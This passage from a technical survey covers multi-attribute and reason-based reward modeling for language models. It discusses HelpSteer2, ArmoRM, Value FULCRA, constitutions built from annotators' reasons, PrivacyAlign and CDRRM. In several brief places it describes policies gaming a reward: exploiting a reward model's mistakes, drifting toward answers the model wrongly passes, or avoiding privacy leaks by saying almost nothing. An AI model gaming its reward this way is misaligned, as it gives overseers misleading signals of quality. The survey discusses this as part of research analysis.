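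The table shows how well the annotators agreed, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance). It also shows each attribute's weight in the reward and how closely the attribute tracks helpfulness.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness | Weight |
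|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 | 0.8 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 | 0 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on the HelpSteer2 ratings. It scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench, averaged over the four main categories. The same base model scored 79.1 after training on the crowdsourced Open Assistant dataset, 73.9 after HH-RLHF and 66.1 after the original HelpSteer. A 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained on the same ratings reached 92.0, the highest score on the leaderboard in June 2024.

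These comparisons show that HelpSteer2 is good data, but they don't show that the separate scores make it good. The original HelpSteer had the same five attributes and still came last. It had only one annotator per answer, and its answers came from weaker models, so better answers and more careful annotation probably explain most of HelpSteer2's improvement.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose the weights, taking the combination that best separated chosen from rejected answers on its prompts. The benchmark's labels therefore determined how much correctness counts relative to coherence, and RewardBench is a less independent test of the weighted score.

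An attribute's influence on the ranking depends on how much answers differ on it, as well as on its weight. Most answers in HelpSteer2 are coherent, and coherence ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.65, compared with 1.27 for correctness. Multiplying these deviations by the weights gives 0.29 for coherence and 1.02 for correctness. Correctness therefore has about three and a half times the influence, although its weight is less than twice as large. A developer who wants a value to affect the ranking has to check how much the answers vary on it.

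The policies trained on this reward improved less clearly than the reward model did. Wang, Dong and colleagues used PPO to train a Llama 3 70B policy on the weighted score. Its result on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10, but they had also used MT-Bench to choose the checkpoint. Its result on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward.

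The weights alone can't explain this drop. When Wang, Dong and colleagues used the same weighted score to select pairs for DPO, the policy scored 0.633 on TruthfulQA. They suspect the PPO prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format they used for TruthfulQA.

### Giving the policy the scores it should aim for

A developer can also avoid the weighted sum by telling the policy which scores to aim for. In SteerLM, an NVIDIA method that Wang, Dong and colleagues extended, the reward model labels example answers with attribute scores. The policy then learns to write each answer with its scores included in the input. After training, the developer can ask for helpfulness 4 and verbosity 2, for example, and change these targets without retraining the policy.

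Nothing in the original method made the policy's answers actually match the requested scores. The newer version, SteerLM 2.0, therefore trains the policy towards

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x,y)\, P(y \mid x),$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is an ordinary SFT model's probability of writing answer $y$, and $P(a \mid x,y)$ is the reward model's probability that this answer has the requested scores $a$. Answers that are both natural to write and close to the request become more probable.

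SteerLM 2.0 had the best MT-Bench result of the methods tested (8.28), but it did worse than the SFT starting model on TruthfulQA (0.591 compared with 0.603). Wang, Dong and colleagues tested it with only one set of requested scores: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The results show that the method can produce a good general assistant, but not how closely its responses would match other requested scores.

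### Choosing the weights from the prompt

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, object to fixed weights because the right balance between values depends on the prompt. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all in a mathematics problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, therefore calculates new weights for each prompt.

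The reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues has 19 outputs, which they call objectives, drawn from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total. The 200 annotators of the original HelpSteer rated responses on five of these objectives. GPT-4 rated responses on another five, including honesty and truthfulness, in the UltraFeedback dataset. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's helpfulness separate from HelpSteer's because the two datasets had different judges, who followed different instructions. No example has ratings for all 19 objectives, so each example's loss includes only the ratings it has.

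Training takes two steps. ArmoRM starts from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose body stays frozen, and fits only a new last layer to the ratings. A small network called a gate then learns to turn the prompt into 19 weights $g_k(x)$, which are never negative and add up to one. It learns them from roughly a million ordinary preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the combined score:

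$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(s_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big).$$

The second term corrects for length. Scores on most of the objectives rise with verbosity, so any mixture with positive weights would favor long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues choose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score no longer correlates with verbosity on UltraFeedback. The correction is crude because some questions need a long answer, and a reward model should be able to score it higher.

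ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from and 89.3 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. These averages include a fifth category at half weight, so they are lower than the HelpSteer2 figures above. ArmoRM's largest gains over the Bradley-Terry model were in reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3, and in difficult chat comparisons, from 65.1 to 76.8. Its score on easy chat comparisons fell from 99.4 to 96.9.

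This is a strong result for a small model, but it doesn't show how much the gate helped. Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't report results for a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, and the ratings and pairs they added could account for part of the gain. They also didn't train a policy on ArmoRM's scores.

The preference pairs used to train the gate determine how it weights different values. These pairs include HH-RLHF and votes from Reddit, and Movva and colleagues found that HH-RLHF annotators and Reddit voters have opposite preferences about flippant jokes. The gate can use different weights for the two kinds of prompt, but if one sister would want a blunt draft and another a gentle one, both get the same weights unless their prompts reveal the difference.

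### Ten values from psychology

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) takes its attributes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes ten basic values that people in all cultures recognize but rank differently. It labels each answer on each value: 1 if the answer supports the value, −1 if it opposes it, and 0 if it has no clear connection with it.

Their dataset contains 5,000 answers to 2,500 questions. People had written most of the questions to provoke harmful responses. GPT-4 labeled every answer five times with different instructions, using 58 more specific items that fall under the ten values, and the majority label was used. Three people with master's degrees in psychology then revised the answers on which GPT-4's labels were inconsistent.

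Yao and colleagues trained several small language models to predict the labels. Llama 2 7B had the highest average accuracy, at 83.2 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for BERT-large, an older and much smaller model.

| Value | Its goal | Accuracy of Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 76.5% |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | 94.4% |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 93.5% |
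| Achievement | Personal success through competence | 78.9% |
| Power | Status and control over people or resources | 90.7% |
| Security | Safety and stability | 71.6% |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 96.3% |
| Conformity | Restraint from breaking rules or upsetting others | 76.7% |
| Benevolence | Care for the people close to one | 63.0% |
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting the welfare of all | 89.8% |

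The highest accuracy figures, for hedonism and stimulation, may mean little because few answers in the dataset involve these values. A model could do well on them by always predicting 0, and Yao and colleagues don't report this baseline. Accuracy is lowest for benevolence and security, two of the values that best separate safe from unsafe answers in their data.

Yao and colleagues propose aligning a policy by choosing a target vector $v^*$ and rewarding answers whose own vector $v(x,y)$ is close to it. One of their questions is how much hitmen cost. The first answer says that hiring one is illegal and offers other help. It is labeled +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. The second answer gives prices, and is labeled +1 for achievement and −1 for conformity and security. Suppose the target is +1 on these four values and 0 on the other six. The first answer is then at a Euclidean distance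 of 1 from the target and the second at a distance of 3, so the first gets the higher reward.

The target could come from a panel of experts, a national survey of values or a questionnaire that the user fills in. The main attraction of this approach is that it makes the value judgment explicit. However, Yao and colleagues only outline this training, and they report results for the model that predicts the labels but not for a policy trained this way.

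Using one target for every prompt could also reward a policy for expressing values where they are irrelevant. If the target includes benevolence, for example, the policy could raise its reward by adding a line about caring for others to an answer about train times. People's values describe what matters to them across their lives, and few people want all of those values expressed in every answer.

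Another difficulty is that labels designed for people can change meaning when annotators apply them to a language model's answers. The second answer is labeled as supporting achievement because it completes the task, but Schwartz used "achievement" to mean a person's own success.

### What developers gain from separate scores

Separate scores don't seem to make a reward model more accurate overall. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B once on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and once on helpfulness alone. The five-attribute model scored 92.4 on RewardBench and the helpfulness model scored 93.0. The five-attribute model was slightly better at telling good answers from excellent ones (85.5 compared with 84.2) and slightly worse in the other three categories. With differences this small, neither model is clearly better.

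RewardBench can't test whether a reward model scores each value accurately, though, which is the main purpose of separate scores. It labels only the better response in each pair, so a model could score honesty and tact inaccurately and still pick the right response.

The argument for separate scores is that developers can read and adjust them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues note that a regression model's scores keep their meaning. For helpfulness, a 4 means perfectly helpful and a 0 means not helpful. A developer can therefore remove every supervised fine-tuning example that scores below 3 for correctness. Scores from their best Bradley-Terry model have no fixed zero, and ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 on one benchmark.

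If the weights on the separate value scores change, best-of-N sampling can use the new weights immediately. A policy trained with the old weights has to be retrained, unless it takes the desired scores as input, as in SteerLM.

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2 to test steering. It sets different target profiles across the attributes, rather than assuming that every user wants the same mixture. A language model scores the possible answers using a definition of each attribute and a few examples, and the method picks the answer closest to the target.

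*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes policies trained on mixtures of two ArmoRM objectives and evaluated on five, including three not used in training. This tests whether optimizing for some values affects others. But ArmoRM provides both the training signal and the evaluation scores, so a policy that exploits ArmoRM's mistakes would appear to have improved.

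Labeled outputs don't make the rest of a reward model easy to understand. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for examining reward models, compares ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a single-score model of the same size. For each pair of answers, it finds which of the network's 32 layers is the one by which half of the final score difference has appeared. In Skywork-Reward, this layer is consistently about 90 percent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it is earlier on average but varies much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes these differences to ArmoRM's several objectives and prompt-dependent weights, but the two models were trained differently, so the comparison can't rule out other causes.

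Developers can also add attributes as inputs to a reward model that still gives one score. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models the text of each answer and four measurements of it: length, toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. On HH-RLHF, ten language models trained on the text alone all had an AUC below 0.74. With the measurements added, the best reached 0.84. Software can calculate all four measurements, so adding them needs no further annotation, but they add no information about which values the annotators held.

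NVIDIA's own later recipes, *Nemotron-Cascade* and *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, use a single score.

### Correlated and noisy ratings

Scoring two values separately is only useful if answers sometimes do well on one and badly on the other. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so either one accounts for about 89 percent of the variation in the other. Moving weight between them would hardly change the reward. The dataset also contains few answers that are correct but unhelpful, so a reward model trained on it has few examples from which to learn how to score them.

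Some of this correlation is real, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful. Some of it may come from annotators who form an overall impression and let it influence every rating. Researchers can't separate these causes using the ratings alone.

Scores for different attributes need not be highly correlated. In HelpSteer2, verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness, and Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately helps keep the reward model from scoring answers higher just because they are longer. To separate values in the same way, developers would need answers that show one value without the other, such as honest but tactless answers and tactful but evasive ones.

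Noisy ratings are the other problem. At first, annotators agreed on coherence only slightly more than chance would predict. NVIDIA's team and its contractor clarified the instructions, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three ratings that agreed most. They discarded about half of the annotations, but agreement on coherence and complexity was still only about 0.43.

Using several annotators reduces random error. If their errors are independent, the average of three ratings has a third of the error variance of a single rating. But keeping only the ratings that agree also removes sincere differences of opinion. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement reflects individual preferences and not mistakes. Losing those differences is a small problem for coherence but a serious one for an attribute such as respect for family duty, where disagreement may be the most important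 information in the data.

Labels from language models look more consistent, but consistent labels can still be wrong. In Value FULCRA, the three psychologists agreed much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they labeled answers from scratch. Yao and colleagues take this as support for GPT-4's labels, although people who start from the same suggestion tend to agree even if it is wrong.

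### When one value pays for another

A weighted sum fixes how much of one value makes up for a lack of another. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, one point of helpfulness counts as much as four points of sensitivity. A message that scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for sensitivity gets 3.2, the same as answer B, so training would not favor the gentle message over a cruel one that includes the visiting hours.

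Changing the weights doesn't always solve this. Suppose three drafts score (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2.4, 2.4) on the two attributes. With equal weights, the two lopsided drafts score 2.5 overall and the balanced one scores 2.4. Any other weights that add up to one raise the score of one of the lopsided drafts, while the balanced draft stays at 2.4. No weighted sum can rank the balanced draft first, even if the developer mainly wants to avoid a very low score on either attribute.

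If the reward is the lowest score, the balanced draft wins, and B beats A by 3 to 2. But improving the stronger attribute then doesn't raise the reward. A threshold is less drastic. The developer could, for example, require a sensitivity score of at least 3, which B meets and A doesn't, and rank the remaining answers by helpfulness.

Developers can also apply the requirement to the policy's average score, which gives the problem

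$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{help}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{sens}}] \ge \tau.$$

The usual approach is to train on the reward $s_{\text{help}} + \mu\, s_{\text{sens}}$ and adjust the weight $\mu$ along the way:

$$\mu \leftarrow \big[\,\mu + \eta\,(\tau - \bar{s}_{\text{sens}})\,\big]_+.$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{sens}}$ is the average sensitivity of the latest batch and $\eta$ is the step size. If the requirement is 3, the weight on sensitivity rises when the batch averages 2.5 and falls, though never below zero, when it averages 3.5. Bhalla and colleagues tested a version with constant $\mu$, in which reward shaping subtracts a trait's score at a fixed rate.

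The developer still has to choose $\tau$, but a minimum standard is easier to explain and debate than an exchange rate. An average requirement allows some very insensitive answers as long as others make up for them. A threshold for each answer prevents this, but if all the answers to a prompt fail and receive the same penalty, none is better than the group's average, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. A penalty that grows with the shortfall avoids this problem.

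Both methods need the score to be accurate near the threshold, where a small error can turn a pass into a failure. Training also pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model wrongly passes. Checking for such mistakes requires knowing what the annotators objected to, but a 2 for sensitivity doesn't record whether the problem was the message's tone or its timing.

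## What do annotators' reasons add to their choices?

If annotators also explain why they preferred an answer, the data can show whether they objected to a message's tone or its timing. Researchers have used such reasons mainly to derive principles for a model to follow and to guide a judge, a language model that compares new answers during training.

### One choice, several possible reasons

One user in HelpSteer2 writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Response 1 apologizes for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. Response 2 is longer, names the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context. The annotator preferred Response 2.

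In the note, the annotator calls Response 1 a little snarky and its request for English dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that the annotator wanted more detail. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel, et al., 2026) uses this pair to argue that a choice alone doesn't show the reason for it. "Give more detail" and "don't be dismissive" both predict this choice, but they favor different answers when choosing between a short, warm reply and a long, condescending one.

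The argument for collecting reasons is strongest for a single pair. Across thousands of pairs, some warm answers will be short and some dismissive ones long, so a reward model can learn to separate tone from detail. How well it does this depends on how many such pairs the dataset contains. Written reasons could replace some of these comparisons.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) train reward models on people's reasons as well as their choices. They ask people which of two mushrooms they prefer and which features decided it. If someone mentions color and shape but not weight, the method assumes that weight didn't matter, swaps the two mushrooms' weights and adds the altered pair to the training data with the same label. With three unmentioned features, swapping them in every combination yields seven new pairs from one choice. In tests on mushrooms and flight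 bookings, this method produced accurate reward models from fewer comparisons than training on choices alone did.

Advice about a sick mother has no short list of features that software can swap, as a mushroom does. Also, an annotator who mentions only honesty when explaining a choice may still care about tact.

### Principles from reasons and values

Some developers train models to follow a constitution, a written list of principles. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2025, infers such a list from people's choices. A language model proposes principles that could explain each choice, and the method keeps those that best predict choices across the dataset. The method needs no written reasons, but for the glooben pair the model could easily propose "give more detail".

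Bell and colleagues start from what people wrote. They distinguish contextual principles, which come from reactions to actual answers, from general principles, which come from what people expect of AI in any situation. For contextual principles they use the reasons in HelpSteer2:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrites each reason as one or more principles that don't refer to the particular prompt.
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
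3. GPT-4.1 summarizes the five most central principles in each group as one.
4. A language model applies each summary to the annotated pairs, and may mark it as irrelevant to a pair.

The last step gives each principle a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{choices predicted correctly}}{\text{pairs where the principle is relevant} + 9}.$$

Adding 9 to the denominator lowers scores most for principles that rarely apply. A principle that predicts 9 out of 10 choices scores 0.47, while one that predicts 140 out of 200 scores 0.67.

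This is a sensible guard against flukes, but a rule against helping someone hurt himself may also apply to very few pairs. Current models avoid most harmful answers, so annotators seldom see one to object to. Bell and colleagues found words about safety in 2.5 percent of the HelpSteer2 reasons and words about fairness in 0.7 percent. In PRISM, where people described the principles they wanted AI to follow, and did so before talking to any model, the figures were 10.7 percent for safety and 11.5 percent for fairness.

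The general principles therefore come from PRISM. Its statements come with no choices to predict, so the method ranks groups of similar statements by how closely their members agree. It forms these groups in a way that keeps minority opinions represented. The final constitution has five principles from each source.

Bell and colleagues showed 51 people in the United States this constitution and one they had produced from the HelpSteer2 choices with Inverse Constitutional AI. The table shows how many participants favored each.

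| Question | Reasons and stated values | Choices alone | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you personally prefer? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The survey supports the complete method, but it doesn't show that the reasons helped, because the constitution that uses them also draws on PRISM. The constitution from choices alone consists of rules such as "Directly answer the user's specific request". Participants explained their preferences in 102 comments, and in all 70 that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness, they preferred the constitution with the PRISM principles. To isolate the effect of the reasons, Bell and colleagues would have to compare principles from HelpSteer2's reasons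 with principles from its choices, leaving PRISM out.

Another 50 participants rated six principles each, one at a time. They agreed with both kinds about equally. The only significant difference was on fairness, where the principles from choices alone scored higher (4.33 compared with 4.08 out of 5). Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its principles. A simpler explanation is that people agree with almost any reasonable principle they see on its own, and notice what is missing only when they compare two lists.

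The constitutions also produced different policies. Bell and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on each one with SFT and then DPO, without a separate reward model. GPT-4.1 mini chose between answers by applying a randomly selected principle. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the policy trained on reasons and stated values made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of responses, compared with 37 percent for the other policy. The two policies scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. PRISM may again explain the large difference in harmful answers, because only one of the constitutions has a principle against harm.

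### Reasons as a guide for the judge

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, used annotations more directly, as part of the reward. They studied AI agents that send messages for a user and have access to private information. In one scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of the households that need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One response sends only these details, while another adds the children's malnutrition measurements. An annotator preferred the first response because "it only shares operational data".

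The dataset contains 1,350 pairs of responses, 1,150 for training and 200 for testing, with 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Each training prompt has 2 to 6 annotators, an average of 2.47, and each test prompt has 3 to 5. Annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something relevant, stated which response they preferred and how strongly, and explained why.

Tamber and colleagues built two reward models from these annotations. One is a judge whose input contains the task, the two annotated responses to it, everything the annotators recorded about them, and two new responses from the policy to score. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the policy can't improve by imitating a stronger model.

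The other is a generative reward model that learns from all the training annotations and then scores responses without being given any. It learns to predict the average vote and whether annotators thought each response leaked information. If three annotators vote +2, +2 and −1, for example, the target is +1, which preserves the strength of their preferences. The training targets don't include the annotators' written reasons or the omission labels.

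Both compare answers on a scale from −2 to +2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and the reward model compares every pair in both orders and averages the two scores, so that neither position has an advantage. If $m_{ij}$ is the margin by which answer $i$ beats answer $j$, the reward for answer $i$ is its average margin against the other three:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\ne i} m_{ij}.$$

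An answer with margins of +2, +1 and −1 gets a reward of (2 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Each margin is added for one answer and subtracted for another, so the four rewards always add up to zero.

An agent can avoid leaks by saying almost nothing, so answers less than half as long as the average annotated response lose up to 4 points. If the annotated responses average 100 words, a 25-word answer loses 2 points, which would lower a score of 0.67 to −1.33.

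Tamber and colleagues trained three small policies with each reward. They also tried an earlier reward, CI-RL, which checks a response for strings that GPT-4 had listed as allowed or forbidden and uses no human judgments. The table shows how many responses to the test prompts neither leaked sensitive information nor omitted anything relevant.

| Policy | Before training | String matching | Trained reward model | Judge with annotations |
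|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge with annotations did best for every policy. The trained reward model predicted people's preferences well, with 77 to 83 percent accuracy on the test pairs, but its policies left out too much. With Nemotron, it reduced leaks from 56.1 to 27.8 percent, slightly more than the judge did (28.6 percent). But it increased omissions from 53.4 to 62.4 percent, while the judge reduced them to 51.2 percent.

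This comparison can't show how much the reasons contributed, because the judge had the written reasons, the omission labels and information about the specific prompt, while the trained reward model had none of these when it scored. Tamber and colleagues left out the omission labels because annotators had marked omissions too rarely to train on them reliably. The policies tended to omit information, which suggests that leaving out these labels explains part of the gap.

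Several results suggest that the judge used what the annotators wrote. When the same untrained model scored responses without annotations, the policies became worse than before training. Tamber and colleagues also tested four stronger judges from Google and OpenAI on new responses. With annotations, the judges' average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.47 to 0.71 about leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 about omissions.

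Tamber and colleagues carefully labeled 60 responses themselves to check the judges' accuracy, since judges can agree and still be wrong. The judges' average agreement with these labels on leaks rose from 0.45 without annotations to 0.54 when they could read the annotations for the other response in the pair. Showing the other response's annotations is the more relevant test because in training the judge scores responses that nobody has annotated.

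The judges clearly used the annotations, but they may have relied on the votes and the leak labels instead of the written reasons. None of these comparisons removes only the reasons. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to refer to the annotations in a sentence or two before scoring. But a judge can mention a reason without letting it affect the score, so methods such as R-Align check a judge's reasoning as well as its choice.

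The evaluation also somewhat favors the judge with annotations. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the policies using human annotations for the test prompts, much as the judge had used annotations for the training prompts. On PrivacyLens, an outside privacy test, the Nemotron policy trained with the judge leaked information in 38.3 percent of cases, down from 49.3 percent before training, and became slightly more helpful. This shows that the improvement carries over to other prompts, but Tamber and colleagues didn't run that test on the policies trained with the trained reward model.

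### Rubrics without human reasons

A language model can also infer reasons from the answers. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a large model examine the chosen and rejected answers on the qualities that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and quote the text that supports each finding. The model then writes a short rubric that explains the difference. They keep the rubric only if a judge that follows it picks the answer the annotator chose.

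Liu and colleagues applied this procedure to 3,000 preference pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics for new pairs. An ordinary Qwen3-8B then judged the answers using these rubrics. Its accuracy averaged 85.8 percent over three tests of reward models, compared with 76.4 percent without a rubric. The average was 79.0 percent when the rubric writer had learned from rubrics that the large model produced in one step, without first examining the two answers. Training the rubric writer on 1,000 pairs gave nearly the same accuracy as training it on 3,000, with an average of 85.6 percent.

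The improvement was greatest where style and quality conflict. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether length and polish skew a reward model's scores, the judge with rubrics scored 81.1 percent, compared with 49.8 percent for ArmoRM, which uses 19 separate scores.

One prompt in that test asks for an executive summary of a company's website. Without a rubric, the judge preferred a long response with headings, even though it broke off mid-sentence. With the rubric, which required a complete summary, the judge switched to the short response. The rubric also prohibited headings and bullet points that the user hadn't asked for. That rule suits this pair but would penalize many good summaries.

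The check on each rubric removes those that contradict the annotator's choice but keeps those that explain it wrongly, so it doesn't solve the problem of the glooben pair. "Prefer the more detailed answer" would pass, because it leads the judge to the answer the annotator chose.

Good rubrics can therefore make a reward model more accurate even when they don't capture anyone's reasons. Liu and colleagues measured only this accuracy and did not train a policy on the reward model's judgments.

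### Letting people correct the inference

Another option is to show people the model's guess about their reasons and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words* with 450 people who chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between movies.

A language model wrote reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condensed these reasons into ten dimensions. For movies, these included emotional depth and humor, and for dilemmas, they included privacy and respect for tradition. Each participant then made 20 choices. A small preference model used these choices to learn how much that person cared about each dimension.

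After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences. For example, someone who picked *The Color Purple* over the comedy *Meet the Spartans* might see the inference that they love emotional depth. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could move it to any of five levels from "skip" to "love". A control group only made choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues combined choices and edits in one formula. Let $u_t$ be the difference between the chosen and the rejected option on the ten dimensions in choice $t$, $\theta$ the person's weights, and $\bar\theta$ the weights that the edits suggest. The estimate minimizes

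$$-\sum_t \log\sigma(\theta^\top u_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the edits, with $\mu$ setting how strongly.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the model hadn't seen. The first column compares the named dimensions with ten random ones, and the others show the effect of adding the edits to the named dimensions.

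| Choices | Named dimensions | Confirm or remove | Change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +8.1 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Movies | +6.8 | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.6 |

The named dimensions helped more than the edits. These dimensions came from a language model's general knowledge of why people choose, and participants didn't have to explain anything. The edits helped most after only a few choices, and their advantage shrank as the number of choices grew.

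The gains from editing also depend on choosing $\mu$ well. The value used during the experiment turned out to be too high on the dilemmas, so Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these gains using the values that worked best for other participants.

These are small models of individual people, and the experiment did not involve a reward model for a language model's answers. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the same procedure to such answers, 15 dimensions captured 6 percent of the variation between answers, compared with about 15 percent for movies and dilemmas. They did not test these dimensions with people. Answers may differ in too many ways for a short list of reasons to cover.

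### The cost of asking why

Asking annotators for reasons doesn't always take much more effort. Peng and colleagues report that their more detailed questions did not significantly increase labeling effort in a user study. But naming the color of a mushroom is easier than explaining a judgment about privacy. Tamber and colleagues required at least 12 words of explanation for each choice, and 6 more for each leak or omission the annotator marked.

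Annotators earned £10 an hour. If each annotation took ten minutes, the 3,516 in the dataset would have cost £5,860, not counting discarded work. At the same rate, annotating all 82,000 pairs in the training mixture for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model would cost about £340,000. A judge that reads annotations for the prompt it is scoring needs them for every training prompt, while a trained reward model can also score prompts that nobody has annotated.

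Money spent on collecting reasons could instead pay for more choices. None of these studies compares a dataset with reasons to a larger, equally expensive dataset of choices alone, so they don't show which is the better use of the money.

### Do people know why they chose?

Annotators may choose quickly and then write down whatever reason justifies the choice. Some may have had no settled preference for a reason to explain. A judge that follows such reasons will learn to reward qualities that had little to do with the annotators' preferences.

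People's approval of a description of their tastes is weak evidence that it helps predict what they will choose. In the movie experiment, confirming or removing inferences didn't make the model's predictions more accurate, yet participants clearly preferred the resulting description to the one based on their choices alone.

Other results suggest that stated reasons are at least partly accurate. On moral dilemmas, the same kind of edit improved predictions by 4.5 points, which would be unlikely if people's explanations had nothing to do with their choices. Movva and colleagues also found that annotators' reasons matched features that distinguished the two answers far more often than would be expected by chance. But a reason can match a real difference between the answers even if that difference didn't decide the choice.

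Tamber and colleagues used a language model to look for explanations that contradicted the annotator's choice or mentioned things that weren't in the responses. They then reviewed the annotators whose explanations it flagged most often and removed the unreliable ones. This catches careless work but misses invented reasons that fit the choice.

None of these studies directly tests whether the stated reason caused the choice. A study could test this by changing a response and asking for a new choice. If the request for English put the annotator off in the glooben pair, removing it from Response 1 should make that response more attractive, while adding detail should matter less.

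A reason that an annotator constructs after choosing may still be useful. An annotator who chose on impulse might agree with the reason on reflection, and a developer might prefer to train the reward model on the standard it expresses. The resulting model could be worse at predicting people's actual choices, so the developer has to decide whether the model should learn to predict those choices or to apply the standard.

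## Which answers should annotators compare?

Annotators can only explain their choice between the answers they are shown. If both answers express the same values, the choice can't show which values an annotator prefers, however carefully anyone labels it.

The Bradley-Terry loss shows why. Suppose a reward model's score has one part for the values an answer expresses and another for everything else, such as accuracy and style:

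$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top v(x,y) + q(x,y).$$

Here $v(x,y)$ lists how strongly the answer expresses each value, $\theta$ holds the weights that training has to learn, and $q(x,y)$ is the rest. The loss uses only the difference $d$ between the two scores, and its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\big(v(x,y^+) - v(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the two answers express the same values, the last bracket is zero and the pair doesn't change the weights. Suppose both answers advise the sister to tell her brother now, and one is better written. The pair can teach the reward model about writing, but not about whether honesty should come before sparing him distress. The annotator could usefully note that both answers ignore the brother's feelings, but this loss can't use that note.

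### Supervised fine-tuning sets the starting point

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that language models express during training. They took 550 value-laden questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent.

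Averaging the probabilities gives a model's stance on a topic. The drift in a stance is its probability after a stage of training minus its probability before, so a model whose support for immigration goes from 0.30 to 0.50 has a drift of +0.20. This is a rough measure of values because, as Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge, opposing immigration on economic grounds counts the same as opposing it on cultural grounds.

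They first ran SFT on Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, while Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers by 0.38, and that share nearly peaked within the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the neutral share (+0.01) but raised the supportive share by 0.15.

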